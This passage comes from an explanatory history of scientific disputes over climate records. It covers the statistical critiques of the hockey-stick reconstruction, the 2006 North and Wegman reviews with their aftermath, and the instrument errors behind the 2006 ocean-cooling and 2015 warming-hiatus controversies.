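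The two sides also disagreed about how high an RE has to be to be significant. Mann and his colleagues had used random series with little persistence and put the threshold at 0. McIntyre and McKitrick used their 10,000 simulated PC1s and put it at 0.59, which the reconstruction did not reach.

Huybers found a mistake in that figure. The original method scales the reconstruction to match the variance of the thermometer record. McIntyre and McKitrick's program left out this step, so their random reconstructions had about a quarter of the variance of real temperatures. An unrelated series with the full variance scores about −1 on average, because its own variations add to the error, while one with a quarter of the variance scores about −0.25. The random reconstructions therefore scored too high, which made the threshold too high. When Huybers added the missing step, the threshold returned to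 roughly the original 0.

McIntyre and McKitrick replied in the same journal and summarised the exchange in *Huybers’ and von Storch-Zorita Comments, and Our Replies* (2005). The threshold remained in dispute, and Ammann and Wahl examined it again in *The importance of the geophysical context in statistical evaluations of climate reconstruction procedures* (2007), a companion to their main paper.

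### Access to data and code

The first complaints had been about data. In 2003 McIntyre and McKitrick published a recalculation in which the fifteenth century came out warmer than the twentieth. They also found errors in the published list of proxies. In a correction printed in *Nature* in July 2004, Mann and colleagues acknowledged that the list included 34 tree-ring series they had not used and left out two they had used, but wrote that none of these errors affected their results.

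With the correction, Mann and his colleagues released a full archive of their data and a longer description of the method, which acknowledged the unusual centring. McIntyre and McKitrick had found the centring in a Fortran program on Mann's file server. It had never been described in print, and the 1998 paper had called the analysis conventional. McIntyre and McKitrick published their account of the bias nearly seven years after that paper. They also complained that the archive still lacked the calculations behind the 1400 step, which they had to reconstruct.

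They had asked for openness, and they published their own programs with their 2005 paper. Huybers read the code, saw that the scaling step was missing, and had a comment criticizing the paper ready within seven months. This is perhaps the clearest evidence in the dispute of how much open code can speed up correction.

### Rebuilding the curve

A biased PC1 matters only if it changes the final temperature curve, because PC1 is one of 22 indicators in the 1400 step and the calibration gives each its own weight. In a RealClimate post called *On Yet Another False Claim by McIntyre and McKitrick* (2005), Mann had already rejected the charge that centring produced the hockey stick, but independent tests were more informative.

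von Storch and Zorita (2005), in *Comment on “Hockey sticks, principal components, and spurious significance”*, ran the test in a climate simulation, where the true temperature is known. They found that the centring had little effect on the final reconstruction. Hans von Storch was himself a prominent critic of Mann's method on other grounds, which gives this finding some weight.

Eugene Wahl of Alfred University and Caspar Ammann of the National Center for Atmospheric Research rebuilt the whole method and published the code. Their version closely matched the original. They then changed one choice at a time. One disputed choice concerned a Canadian series from the Gaspé peninsula, which rested on few trees in the early fifteenth century. Mann's team had extended it back from 1404 to 1400 by repeating its first value.

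| Version of the 1400–1449 step | RE on withheld years | Highest 15th-century value, °C |
|---|---|---|
| Original method, rebuilt | 0.48 | – |
| Without Gaspé, short centring | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Without Gaspé, full centring and scaling | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Without Gaspé or bristlecones, full centring and scaling | −0.20 | about 0.35 |
| McIntyre and McKitrick's version, rebuilt | −0.56 | 0.53 |
| All tree-ring series used singly, no principal components | 0.36 | – |
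| The same, without bristlecones | 0.06 | 0.17 |

Switching from short to full centring raised the reconstructed temperatures for the fifteenth century by about 0.05 °C. Removing the Gaspé series raised those for the first half of that century by a similar amount. The highest thermometer readings of the late twentieth century were about 0.8 °C on this scale, so the blade remained well above the shaft in every version, including those that Wahl and Ammann rejected. The IPCC's 2007 report also put the effect of the principal components at about 0.05 °C, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Hit somebody! (The hockey song)*.

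McIntyre and McKitrick were therefore right about the bias, the failure to disclose it, and the poor match with individual years. None of this changed the curve much. The warm fifteenth century in their own reconstruction depended on leaving out the bristlecones and the scaling of variance, and that reconstruction did worse in the withheld years than a constant guess.

The objection to the bristlecone pines is harder to dismiss. In Wahl and Ammann's own calculations, the 1400–1449 step fails without them when the North American trees enter as principal components. They took this as a sign that the trees contain real climate information. They argued that a tree can carry such information without responding to local temperature, since rainfall in the south-western United States varies with El Niño, which affects temperature worldwide. McIntyre and McKitrick took the same failure as a sign that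 the reconstruction depended on one doubtful kind of tree. A test on 48 years of the nineteenth century can hardly settle this, because it cannot show that a link between rainfall in Nevada and the temperature of the hemisphere held for six centuries. The question matters less from 1450 onwards, since the 1450–1499 step still had an RE of about 0.42 without the bristlecones.

### Flattened variability

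Von Storch and five colleagues raised a different objection in *Science* in 2004. They added noise to a climate model's simulated temperatures for the past millennium to make artificial proxies, then tried to recover the temperatures with regression methods like Mann's. The recovered temperatures varied less than the simulated ones, and the researchers suggested that the real climate might have varied at least twice as much as the reconstructions showed.

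The reason is a general property of regression on noisy data. Suppose half of a proxy's variance is temperature and half is noise. The best estimate of temperature is half the proxy's departure from its average, because the other half is probably noise. A century that was really 0.6 °C below average would be reconstructed as 0.3 °C below. Scaling the reconstruction up to match the variance of the thermometer record, as Mann's method did, would bring it to about 0.42 °C below, still short of the true 0.6 °C.

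Wahl and Ammann replied that von Storch's group had applied the method incorrectly and so exaggerated the loss. From their own data, they estimated a loss of about 0.04 °C for 1400 to 1449, but they conceded that this might be a lower limit and that the question remained open. Flattening makes both warm and cold periods of the past look milder than they were, though it does not create a blade. It therefore affects any claim about how unusual a particular decade is, and makes it risky to compare a thermometer reading for a single year, such as 1998, with the peaks of a reconstruction.

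### Trees that stopped following the thermometers

All these methods assume that trees responded to temperature in past centuries as they did in the calibration period. In February 1998, two months before the first hockey-stick paper, Keith Briffa and colleagues reported in *Nature* that trees at high northern latitudes had become less sensitive to temperature in recent decades. Until about 1960, the width and density of their rings had followed summer temperature fairly well. After that, measured temperatures rose but many of the tree-ring series did not. Researchers call this the divergence problem.

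It is roughly the opposite of the bristlecone problem, in which trees grew more than the temperature could explain. Drought may be part of the cause, since a 2000 study of Alaskan white spruce attributed the trees' reduced growth to drought brought on by warmer temperatures. If warmth itself makes trees stop responding, rings from a warm spell in the Middle Ages could look like those from a cooler one, and the reconstruction would understate how warm it was. If the cause is something new to the twentieth century, such as pollution, the older rings are still reliable.

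Mann's verification could not distinguish between these possibilities because the withheld years ended in 1901, before the divergence began. His calibration ran to 1980 and so included about twenty years of the divergence. A better test would need more recent tree-ring samples and proxies that do not depend on trees.

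## The 2006 reviews of the hockey stick and what came after

In June 2005, four months after McIntyre and McKitrick's main paper, two Republican congressmen wrote to Mann, Bradley and Hughes. Joe Barton chaired the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, and Ed Whitfield chaired its subcommittee on investigations. They asked each scientist for a list of all his research funding, the location of the data for every study he had published, and the exact code that had produced his results. They also asked whether he had calculated R² for the fifteenth century, and what the result was.

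Sherwood Boehlert, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, called this a "misguided and illegitimate investigation". Ralph Cicerone, president of the National Academy of Sciences, offered Congress a study by the National Research Council instead. Barton turned the offer down, and in November Boehlert requested the study himself. Barton's staff had meanwhile asked Edward Wegman, a statistician at George Mason University, for advice, and he recruited two more statisticians, David Scott and Yasmin Said. Congress therefore received two reports on the hockey stick within about three weeks.

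| | National Research Council | Wegman's team |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Boehlert, House Science Committee | Barton and Whitfield, House Energy and Commerce Committee |
| Authors | Twelve scientists, two of them statisticians | Three statisticians |
| Task | Assess all the evidence on temperatures over 2,000 years and its importance | Check whether McIntyre and McKitrick's criticisms were valid |
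| Outside review | Thirteen named reviewers, with two overseers | Informal comments from people Wegman chose |
| Release | 22 June 2006 | 14 July 2006 |

Whitfield told his subcommittee that Wegman's team was unpaid, completely independent and peer-reviewed. Bart Stupak, the senior Democrat, objected that the majority had paid for the report and had taken no advice from a climatologist, according to the hearing record, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Questions Surrounding the 'Hockey Stick' Temperature Studies* (2006). The three statisticians state that they were not paid.

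### The North committee's findings

Gerald North, an atmospheric scientist at Texas A&M University, chaired the National Research Council committee. Its statisticians were Peter Bloomfield and Douglas Nychka, and other members worked on tree rings, corals and ice. John Christy of UAH was also a member, as was John Wallace, who had chaired the 2000 panel on the satellite gap. The committee heard from more than two dozen people. Its outside reviewers included Huybers, who had criticised both sides' statistics, and the physicist Richard Muller, who had publicly supported McIntyre and McKitrick. The Council notes that the reviewers commented on a draft but were not asked to endorse the conclusions and did not see the final text.

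The committee graded its confidence by period and by type of claim:

| Claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The last few decades of the twentieth century were warmer, globally, than any comparable period in the previous 400 years | High |
| Large-scale temperature estimates for 900 to 1600 | Less |
| The Northern Hemisphere was warmer in those decades than in any comparable period of the past millennium | "Plausible" |
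| The 1990s were the warmest decade, and 1998 the warmest year, of the millennium | Even less than for the previous claim |
| Any statement about hemispheric or global averages before about 900 | Very little |

The decline is mainly due to a shortage of well-dated proxies. Fewer than 30 annual records reach back to the year 1000, and very few are from the tropics or the Southern Hemisphere. None of the large-scale reconstructions the committee examined showed medieval temperatures as high as those of the late twentieth century, but some of them shared data, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked.

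"Plausible" caused confusion because the committee had not defined it. In the comments on RealClimate's *National Academies Synthesis Report* (2006), Gavin Schmidt said the committee had given odds of about two to one at its press conference, which would match the IPCC's "likely". A reader who had listened to the same press conference thought the two-to-one odds applied to the phrase "less confidence" and that "plausible" meant the committee could not put a number on it.

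The committee had good reason to doubt the claims about 1998 and the 1990s. A 95% error range applies to one point on the curve at a time, but a claim that one decade was the warmest depends on all the others too. If the errors in a hundred decades were independent, the chance that every true value lay inside its 95% range would be 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. The error ranges therefore have to be considerably wider than the published ones to bound the warmest decade of the millennium.

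Mann's 1999 paper had called these claims only "likely". RealClimate, the blog he co-founded, argued that if the late twentieth century was unusually warm on average, an exceptionally warm year within it would probably be a record too, unless temperatures had varied more from year to year in earlier centuries. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the reconstructed long-term averages are right, and these are least certain in the early part of the curve.

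### What the committee made of the statistical criticisms

The National Research Council committee repeated McIntyre and McKitrick's random-number test of short centring, on a smaller scale, and found the same bias. It advised against short centring but judged that it did not "unduly influence" the hemispheric curve, because researchers who had used no principal components had obtained similar curves.

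They were more concerned that the curve relied heavily on data from the western United States for the period before the sixteenth century. They advised researchers reconstructing temperature to avoid trees with "strip-bark" growth, which is common among old bristlecones.

Each side was partly right about the verification scores. The committee agreed with Mann that R² is a poor measure of merit, and gave an example of a reconstruction with a perfect R² of 1 but a CE of −18.9, because it rises and falls at the right times but by the wrong amounts. But the committee regarded RE, the score Mann had relied on, as a minimum requirement, and CE as a more demanding and particularly useful one. Wahl and Ammann's rebuilt version of the hockey stick had CE values between 0.10 and −0.22, depending on how far back it went. A value near or below zero means the reconstruction has little skill for averages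 over periods shorter than the test period.

Even the right score would have been based on too little data. The committee calculated that 45 withheld years contain only about nine independent pieces of information about changes from decade to decade. It concluded that the published reconstructions had understated their uncertainty. This criticism, probably the most serious in the report, applied to the whole field.

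The committee wrote that all research benefits from open access to published data, that a clear explanation of the methods is "mandatory", and that other researchers should have what they need to reproduce a result. It was more hesitant about computer code because of intellectual property rights, and it did not rule on who had withheld what from whom. Tree-ring researchers could already share data through a public data bank they had run since 1974.

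The committee thought the case for human-caused warming rested mainly on the measured rise in greenhouse gases, the thermometer record, calculations of how those gases trap heat, and climate models. It wrote that the consensus would not change substantively if the world had been as warm a thousand years ago as today. A warm Middle Ages would not be especially reassuring, either. Unless the climate warmed by itself, a modest change in the Sun or in volcanic activity must have caused the warmth, which would suggest that the climate responds strongly to outside influences.

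### The Wegman report

In *Ad Hoc Committee Report on the 'Hockey Stick' Global Climate Reconstruction*, Wegman, Scott and Said called McIntyre and McKitrick's criticisms "valid and compelling". They thought someone without statistical training could easily overlook the centring mistake, and they were not sure Mann's team had noticed it. They judged that Mann's analysis could not support his claims about the 1990s and 1998. The North committee had less confidence in those two claims than in anything else Mann's team had concluded about the millennium, so the two reports nearly agreed on this point.

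Wegman's team also studied co-authorship in the field. At least 43 researchers had written papers with Mann, so the team argued that studies might be less independent than they looked, and that the field had relied too much on peer review by people who knew each other. The team also found that climate researchers who depended on statistics hardly ever worked with statisticians.

Co-authorship is weak evidence of lenient peer review. Specialists in a small field often write papers together, and Wegman's count of 43 co-authors does not show that any of them had reviewed Mann's work, leniently or otherwise. Two reconstructions share errors if they share data, whether or not their authors know each other, and the North committee had already raised the problem of shared data. Wegman's recommendation that scientists should not assess their own papers for the IPCC is more persuasive, since Mann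 had helped write the chapter that featured his graph.

Wegman's team did not recalculate the temperature curve with correct centring, so they could not say whether the error mattered. They reproduced McIntyre and McKitrick's calculation but not Mann's work. They blamed incomplete documentation, although Wahl and Ammann had already rebuilt Mann's work in a paper the North committee cited. In 2010 an anonymous Canadian blogger called Deep Climate examined the code and found that the twelve sample hockey sticks in one of Wegman's diagrams came from the 100 most hockey-stick-shaped results out of 10,000. Most of the results were less striking, so readers of the diagram would have wrongly thought that the method routinely produced such strong shapes.

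Under questioning at the July hearings, North said that he did not dispute Wegman's criticism of the method, but that a flawed method did not make the conclusions false. Wegman replied in his testimony, "Method Wrong + Answer Correct = Bad Science."

### Two claims of victory

Each side found support in the 2006 reviews. Mann's colleagues at RealClimate wrote that the North committee had "found reason to support the key mainstream findings of past research", and that nothing in its report supported accusations of misconduct. They complained about the National Academies' press release, *'High Confidence' That Planet Is Warmest in 400 Years* (2006), because they expected people to take its title to mean that there was no confidence in findings about earlier periods. On the day Wegman's report came out, The Wall Street Journal wrote in its editorial *Hockey Stick Hokum* that there was "no reason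 to believe" Mann or his graph. Mann replied in Mongabay's *War of words over new climate change report, 'hockey stick' model* (2006) that Wegman's report had not been peer reviewed and added "nothing new".

Critics asked whether the 1998 method was sound, and both reports found that part of it was not. Mann's supporters asked whether the late twentieth century was warmer than earlier centuries, and only the North committee had examined the evidence on that. A newspaper could report either answer accurately, and its readers' impression of who had won would depend on which one it reported. RealClimate's *Followup to the 'Hockeystick' Hearings* (2006) described the scientists who testified as nearly unanimous on the key points.

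### The plagiarism findings

In December 2009 Deep Climate noticed that passages in Wegman's account of tree rings closely resembled a textbook by Raymond Bradley, Mann's co-author. Bradley complained to George Mason University. In *Strange Scholarship in the Wegman Report* (2010), the computer scientist John Mashey claimed that 35 of the report's 91 pages were mostly plagiarised, often with errors or bias added. He also wrote that a member of Barton's staff had supplied much of the source material. DeSmog's *Wegman's Report Highly Politicized* (2010) alleged that the staff member, Peter Spencer, had coached the team throughout. DeSmog campaigns against climate scepticism, so its account of motives needs some caution.

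In 2011 the journal *Computational Statistics & Data Analysis* retracted a 2008 paper by Wegman, Said and two others because it contained copied text. The paper extended the 2006 report's study of Mann's co-authors. Wegman's team had complained about lax peer review, but the journal had accepted their paper within a week of submission. In 2012 George Mason University reprimanded Wegman over the paper. A separate university panel unanimously cleared the 2006 report of misconduct. It found extensive paraphrasing in a background section but judged that the team had cited the original often enough.

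Wegman's lawyer denied that his client had ever plagiarised, and defenders of the report argued that copied background text has no bearing on the statistics. They are right about the centring error, which the North committee also found by its own calculation. The copying does more to undermine the claim that the team were careful outsiders. DeSmog's *Strange Falsifications in Wegman Report* (2011) quotes the team's admission that none of them had "any real expertise in paleoclimate reconstruction".

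### Later reconstructions

Mann and his colleagues published a new reconstruction in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2008, using more than 1,200 proxy records and two statistical methods. Recent Northern Hemisphere warmth appeared unusual compared with at least the past 1,300 years whether or not they included tree rings, and with the past 1,700 years if they did. One of the methods also gave a warmer Middle Ages than the 1999 curve.

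McIntyre and McKitrick objected that the new reconstruction included sediment records from a Finnish lake that modern farming and building had disturbed, and that it used them upside down. Mann replied that the sign of a proxy does not matter to a regression. This is true when the regression sets the sign from the calibration period, but the sign will be wrong if human disturbance produced the modern part of the record. When Mann's group later left out both the tree rings and the suspect series, the reconstruction passed its tests only back to about 1500. The claim that recent warmth was unusual with or without tree rings was therefore weaker for the Middle Ages than it had first seemed.

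PAGES 2k, an international project on the climate of the last 2,000 years, tried to avoid disputes over which proxies to use by having regional specialists choose them using stated criteria. In 2013 it published separate reconstructions for seven continental regions, based on 511 records. The average temperature across the regions was higher in 1971 to 2000 than at any time in nearly 1,400 years, though Europe had probably been warmer in the first century. Critics found errors here too. McIntyre pointed out that one Arctic lake record was upside down, and the group corrected its Arctic data.

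By 2017 the project had a public database of 692 records. In 2019 members applied seven statistical methods to it and got similar histories of global temperature, in which the fastest warming of the past 2,000 years came in the second half of the twentieth century. A companion study found that the warmest period of those 2,000 years fell in the twentieth century for more than 98% of the globe, whereas earlier warm and cold periods had peaked at different times in different places.

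The IPCC put the 2019 curve in the first figure of its 2021 summary for policymakers. It stated with high confidence that the world had warmed faster since 1970 than in any other 50-year period of at least the past 2,000 years. In 2006 the North committee had placed very little confidence in any statement about temperatures before 900. Confidence increased because there were more records and better tests, but all seven methods used the same database, so any error in it would affect all of them.

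Reconstructions still depend on the choices researchers make. In a 2021 experiment, fifteen groups independently reconstructed Northern Hemisphere summer temperatures from the same tree-ring data. All fifteen reconstructions showed strong recent warming, but they differed in average temperature and in the size of past swings. The experiment was designed to measure this kind of structural uncertainty, which the differences between UAH and RSS had already shown in the satellite record.

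In 2024 Jan Esper and two colleagues reported in *Nature* that the summer of 2023 was the warmest in 2,000 years on Northern Hemisphere land outside the tropics. They relied on tree rings for the earlier centuries. The North committee had trusted claims about single years least, but this one is better supported than the 1999 claim about 1998, because the summer of 2023 was about 2 °C warmer than the late nineteenth century and more than half a degree above the range Esper's team estimated for natural variation.

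Later research has supported and extended the conclusion that the North committee called plausible. The committee's doubts about the method, the bristlecones and the error ranges also proved sound.

### The emails of 2009 and the inquiries

In November 2009 someone copied more than a thousand emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia in England and put them on the internet. In the most quoted one, from 1999, Phil Jones, the unit's director, wrote that he had used "Mike's Nature trick" to "hide the decline". He meant the decline in Briffa's tree-ring series after 1960, an example of the divergence problem. For the cover of a World Meteorological Organization booklet, Jones had joined thermometer readings onto the tree-ring curve without saying so.

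In another email, sent in July 2004, Jones wrote that he and Kevin Trenberth would keep two papers by sceptics out of the next IPCC report, "even if we have to redefine what the peer-review literature is". McKitrick had co-written at least one of the papers. Trenberth, Hurrell's co-author in the satellite dispute, was leading a chapter of the report with Jones. According to Skeptical Science's *Climategate*, the first two drafts left out the McKitrick paper, but the final text mentioned it and rejected its conclusion. McKitrick says the reasons given for rejecting it were contrived.

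Several inquiries followed. In Britain, a parliamentary committee and a panel chaired by Lord Oxburgh, a geologist, reported in early 2010. Oxburgh's panel found no deliberate malpractice in the unit's papers but was surprised, as Wegman had been, that the researchers had not worked closely with professional statisticians. The most detailed inquiry, led by the former civil servant Muir Russell, reported in July. It did not doubt the scientists' rigour and honesty, but it criticised them for consistently failing to be open and judged the 1999 cover graph misleading because nothing on it explained the splice.

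Muir Russell's team also tested one of the accusations directly. They downloaded public weather-station data, wrote their own program in less than two days, and obtained global temperature trends like those of the East Anglia record. This is better evidence than interviews because anyone who doubted the result could repeat the analysis.

In the United States, Pennsylvania State University, where Mann then worked, cleared him in 2010, and the inspector general of the National Science Foundation closed its own case in 2011 without finding evidence of misconduct. Critics complained that Penn State had dismissed three of the four allegations against him at a preliminary stage, and that Oxburgh's panel had read only eleven papers in a few weeks. The complaints have some force if the question is whether the inquiries re-examined the science, because most of them looked only at conduct. The evidence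 about the curve itself comes from the later reconstructions.

### Mann's defamation case

In July 2012 a blog of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a post in which Rand Simberg compared Mann to Jerry Sandusky, a Penn State football coach convicted of child abuse, and wrote that Mann had "molested and tortured data". Mark Steyn quoted this on the website of *National Review* and called the hockey stick "fraudulent". Mann sued both writers and both organisations that October.

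The case took more than eleven years to reach a jury. In 2016 the District of Columbia's highest court let it go ahead, partly because a jury could infer from the inquiries that the writers knew, or recklessly ignored, that the accusation was false. The trial judge dismissed the claims against the two organisations in 2021. In February 2024 the jury found that Simberg and Steyn had defamed Mann and awarded him one dollar in compensation from each, plus punitive damages of $1,000 from Simberg and $1 million from Steyn.

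Most of the rulings since then have gone against Mann. In January 2025 Judge Alfred Irving ordered him to pay *National Review* about $530,000 in legal costs. In March the judge cut Steyn's punitive damages to $5,000 and penalised Mann and his lawyers for giving the jury misleading figures about research grants Mann said he had lost. In May he ordered Mann to pay about $477,000 towards the costs of Simberg and the Competitive Enterprise Institute.

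## Two disputes over ocean temperatures

Short centring and UAH's sign error each took about seven years to expose. In 2006 three American oceanographers reported that the upper ocean was cooling, and one of them found the mistake within five months. Sea temperatures were also central to a later argument about whether surface warming had slowed after 1998. Scientists tested the disputed temperatures in less than two years but still disagreed about the slowdown.

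### A loss of heat

The ocean absorbs more than 80% of the heat from global warming, so its heat content is close to a direct measure of the warming. Lyman, Willis and Johnson (2006), in *Recent cooling of the upper ocean*, estimated that the heat in the top 750 metres rose by 8.1 (±1.4) × 10²² joules between 1993 and 2003, then fell by 3.2 (±1.1) × 10²² joules, about 40% of that gain, between 2003 and 2005. The loss averaged 1.0 watt per square metre over the Earth's whole surface. Perkins reported in Science News that the water had cooled by only about 0.03 °C on average.

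The three oceanographers estimated the error range by testing how far gaps in coverage could mislead them. Satellites map the height of the sea surface, which rises and falls with the heat below it. For each year, the oceanographers averaged the satellite heights only at the places where someone had measured the water's temperature, then compared the result with the average of the full map. By 2005 the difference was equivalent to only 0.6 × 10²² joules, so the cooling was too large to be caused by patchy sampling. But the test assumed that the thermometers were accurate.

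The team had some reason to worry about the thermometers, because the cooling began just as a new network, Argo, was taking over. Argo floats are robots that sink as deep as 2,000 metres, drift, and measure the water on the way back up. When the team repeated the calculation without the floats, the cooling was weaker and much less certain but still there. With the floats alone, it was about as large as in the original calculation. They concluded that the cooling was real.

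Willis described the cooling to reporters as a "speed bump" on the way to global warming. According to NASA's *Correcting Ocean Cooling*, people on blogs and talk radio cited it as proof that global warming was not happening.

### Two budgets that did not balance

Sea level provides a check on ocean heat. Water expands as it warms, and melting land ice adds more water, so

sea-level rise = expansion from heat + added water

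Scientists measure the three terms with different instruments. Radar satellites measure the height of the sea, floats and ship-launched probes measure its heat, and since 2002 a pair of satellites called GRACE has measured the movement of water through its effect on gravity. If the heat and water terms do not add up to the sea level term, at least one of the three is wrong.

Lyman and his colleagues used a conversion of 5.1 × 10²² joules per centimetre of sea level. At that rate, the heat loss they reported should have lowered the sea by about 6 mm in two years. Radar satellites measured a rise of about 3 mm a year over the same period, so added water would have had to contribute about 12 mm, twice the observed rise. The team accepted this and inferred that land ice was melting faster. Later in 2006, the first GRACE studies showed that Greenland and West Antarctica were losing ice, but apparently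 not enough to offset so large a cooling.

The ocean record also conflicted with satellite measurements of the Earth's energy budget. Takmeng Wong's group at NASA's Langley Research Center used satellites to compare the sunlight the Earth absorbs with the heat it radiates to space. By the end of the 1990s the Earth was absorbing about 1.4 watts per square metre more than it radiated. Wong and Willis had compared these measurements with ocean heat up to 2002 and published a finding of good agreement. After 2002 the satellites still showed a surplus, while the ocean record showed a loss. Lyman's paper had suggested that the Earth might have lost the heat to space, but the satellites should have detected such a loss.

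When a budget doesn't balance, the error could be in any of its terms. But ocean heat was the only term the two budgets shared, so it was the most likely source of the error. Wong says his group told Willis, "diplomatically of course", that the signs pointed to a problem in his data. Willis kept looking for a fault but for months found nothing obvious.

### Faulty floats and falling probes

In February 2007 Willis was preparing a talk on ocean cooling when he added the latest year of data to his maps. They showed almost the whole Atlantic turning implausibly cold, with drops of more than 1.5 °C in places. He compared the readings with satellite sea levels to find which instruments didn't match.

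Willis, Lyman and colleagues gave the full diagnosis in *In Situ Data Biases and Recent Ocean Heat Content Variability* (2008). About 475 floats built at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution had matched their temperatures to the wrong pressures, mostly ones that were too low. Water from 500 metres might be recorded as coming from 470, and because the sea gets colder with depth, the record for 470 metres would then look too cold. These floats had produced about 30,000 profiles, or 8% of Argo's total, and their average temperature error between 400 and 700 metres was more than half a degree.

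The other fault was in the expendable bathythermograph, or XBT, a disposable probe that ships had dropped since the 1960s. An XBT sends temperatures up a thin wire as it falls, and scientists calculate its depth from the elapsed time and an assumed speed. In early 2007 Viktor Gouretski and Peter Koltermann had published a comparison with more accurate instruments that showed the probes reading too warm. Willis and his colleagues paired about 24,000 probe profiles with nearby reliable floats and found that the calculated depths were about 2% too great. A reading labelled 500 metres came from about 490, where the water is warmer. The error was almost zero near the surface and grew steadily with depth, as expected if the assumed speed was wrong but not if the thermometer was faulty.

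| Data used | Change in upper-ocean heat, 2003 to 2006, 10²² joules |
|---|---|
| Everything | −7.7 |
| Everything except the faulty floats | −4.1 |
| Sound floats only | −0.4 (±1.8) |

Some cooling remained in the second row because, each year, accurate floats supplied more of the readings and warm-reading probes supplied fewer. This shift lowered the average even though the sea had hardly changed. The probes gave a heat content 7.5 × 10²² joules higher than the accurate floats did, nearly as much as the ocean had gained in the decade to 2003. Lyman's graph did not show this offset because the team had subtracted each estimate's own average before plotting it.

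RealClimate was reporting the problem by April 2007, the same month the journal received the correction. In *Correction to “Recent cooling of the upper ocean”*, Willis, Lyman and colleagues (2007) attributed the cooling about equally to the two faults and conceded that the original paper had not looked for biases between types of instrument. The correction appeared in August, eleven months after the paper. Willis could correct the error quickly because he had all the readings, other scientists had told him which dataset to suspect, and another year of data had made the error too large to miss.

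The probes had also distorted the older record. Sydney Levitus and his colleagues at NOAA had found that the ocean lost about 6 × 10²² joules in the early 1980s, which climate models could not reproduce. Lyman and his colleagues had also judged this loss significant, and had treated the lack of such swings in the models as a shortcoming. When an Australian-led team corrected the probe data in 2008, most of the swings disappeared. The models had been more accurate than the measurements, although Levitus warned that some of the variability remained and might be real. The correction also raised the estimate of sea-level rise from thermal expansion by about 50%, which largely balanced the sea-level budget for 1961 to 2003. The budget for 2003 to 2007 still did not balance.

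### Where the budgets stand now

The energy budget now balances partly because scientists adjust the satellite data to match ocean measurements. The current satellite instruments, called CERES, detect changes in the Earth's energy surplus well but cannot measure its absolute size to better than about 4 watts per square metre. Scientists therefore set the level using the ocean heating measured from 2005 to 2015, which reduces the uncertainty to about ±0.2 watts per square metre. The satellite and ocean records can still differ on changes over time, but not on the average for those years. Estimates published in June 2026 put the surplus at more than twice its 1976–1995 average.

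The sea-level budget has a gap. Subtracting the added water from the total rise gives the expansion of the ocean at all depths, and therefore its heat gain. In a comparison published by NASA, this estimate followed the year-to-year changes in CERES more closely than the floats did, with a correlation of 0.8. But it also showed more heat than the floats measure above 2,000 metres, and the difference is much larger than the few measurements from deeper water can explain. Either the deep ocean is taking up more heat than those measurements suggest, or one of the terms in the budget still contains an error. Climate scientists warned in 2026 that political and funding decisions threaten the measurements both budgets depend on.

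### Ships, buoys and the "hiatus"

Replacing warm-reading instruments with neutral ones also affected the sea-surface record. In its 2013 report, the IPCC estimated that the surface had warmed between 1998 and 2012 at a third to a half of its 1951–2012 rate. Many people called this slowdown a "hiatus", though the period was short and began with a strong El Niño.

In June 2015 Thomas Karl and eight colleagues, nearly all at NOAA, argued in *Science* that faulty sea temperature data had caused much of the apparent slowdown in warming. Ships' readings are about 0.12 °C warmer than those of buoys in the same place, because of engine-room heat. Ships supplied about 80% of the readings in 1990, but only about 20% by 2015, when buoys supplied the rest. Even if the sea's temperature had not changed, this fall of 60 percentage points would have lowered the average reading by 0.6 × 0.12, or about 0.07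 °C, and the record would have shown false cooling.

Karl's team added 0.12 °C to the buoy readings. Subtracting it from the ship readings instead would have changed the level of the record but not its trend. NOAA's new sea-surface record warmed 0.064 °C per decade faster than the old one from 2000 to 2014. The buoy adjustment accounted for 0.014 °C of this, and giving more weight to the more accurate buoys accounted for 0.012 °C. The largest part, 0.030 °C, came from continuing to correct the ship readings after the Second World War, using night-time air temperatures measured at sea. The old version had assumed that ships needed no correction after the early 1940s.

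With these changes, NOAA's global trend for 1998 to 2012 rose from 0.039 to 0.086 °C per decade. The trend for 2000 to 2014 was 0.116, almost the same as the 0.113 for 1950 to 1999, so Karl's team concluded that there had been no slowdown. But their 90% error range for 2000 to 2014 was ±0.067, so the rate could also have been about half the earlier one. Some people suspected NOAA of adjusting its data to exaggerate warming, but over the whole record since 1880 the corrections lowered the trend from 0.085 to 0.068 °C per decade.

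*Has NOAA 'busted' the pause in global warming?* (Curry 2015), posted the day Karl's paper came out, included the objection that Karl's result was an outlier because satellite measurements of the air showed no such recent warming. But air and surface temperatures are different quantities, and the satellite records were themselves in dispute. Other measurements of the sea surface would be a better test of Karl's result.

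### The subpoena

The House Science Committee, which under Boehlert had commissioned the National Research Council's review of the hockey stick, took a different approach under Lamar Smith, a Texas Republican. In July 2015 Smith asked NOAA for the data behind the study and for its scientists' internal communications. Columbia Law School's *NOAA Refuses to Produce Internal Communications Subpoenaed by House Science Committee* reports that the agency pointed him to data and methods it had already published and later sent scientists to brief the committee. NOAA refused to hand over the communications, citing a "long-standing practice" of keeping scientific deliberations confidential, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NOAA refuses to comply with House science committee subpoena*.

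Smith issued a subpoena on 13 October. In November he threatened further legal steps and asked to interview six officials, including Karl, the American Institute of Physics' news service reported. NOAA's head, Kathryn Sullivan, replied in a letter that she would not let anyone "manipulate the science or coerce the scientists who work for me" (quoted in Saving Seafood, 2015). By the following February NOAA had handed over 301 pages, many of them duplicates. Smith then demanded a wider search, with terms that included "Obama" and "Clean Power Plan", according to Government Executive's *House Science Chairman Pressures NOAA Anew on Climate Change Study* (2016).

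Emails might have shown why Karl's team published when they did, but not whether ship readings were 0.12 °C warmer than buoy readings, which anyone could check from the public data.

### One instrument at a time

A group of six researchers, one of them without any institution, ran the better test. Hausfather, Cowtan and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing recent warming using instrumentally homogeneous sea surface temperature records*, avoided the problem of joining different instruments, and most of the need for homogenisation, by building separate records from buoys alone, from satellites alone and from Argo floats alone. They then compared each with the four composite records in use. The composites' trends for 1997 to 2015, over the areas they all covered, were:

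| Composite sea-surface record | Trend, °C per decade |
|---|---|
| NOAA, old version | 0.07 |
| Japan Meteorological Agency | 0.08 |
| UK Met Office | 0.09 |
| NOAA, new version | 0.12 |

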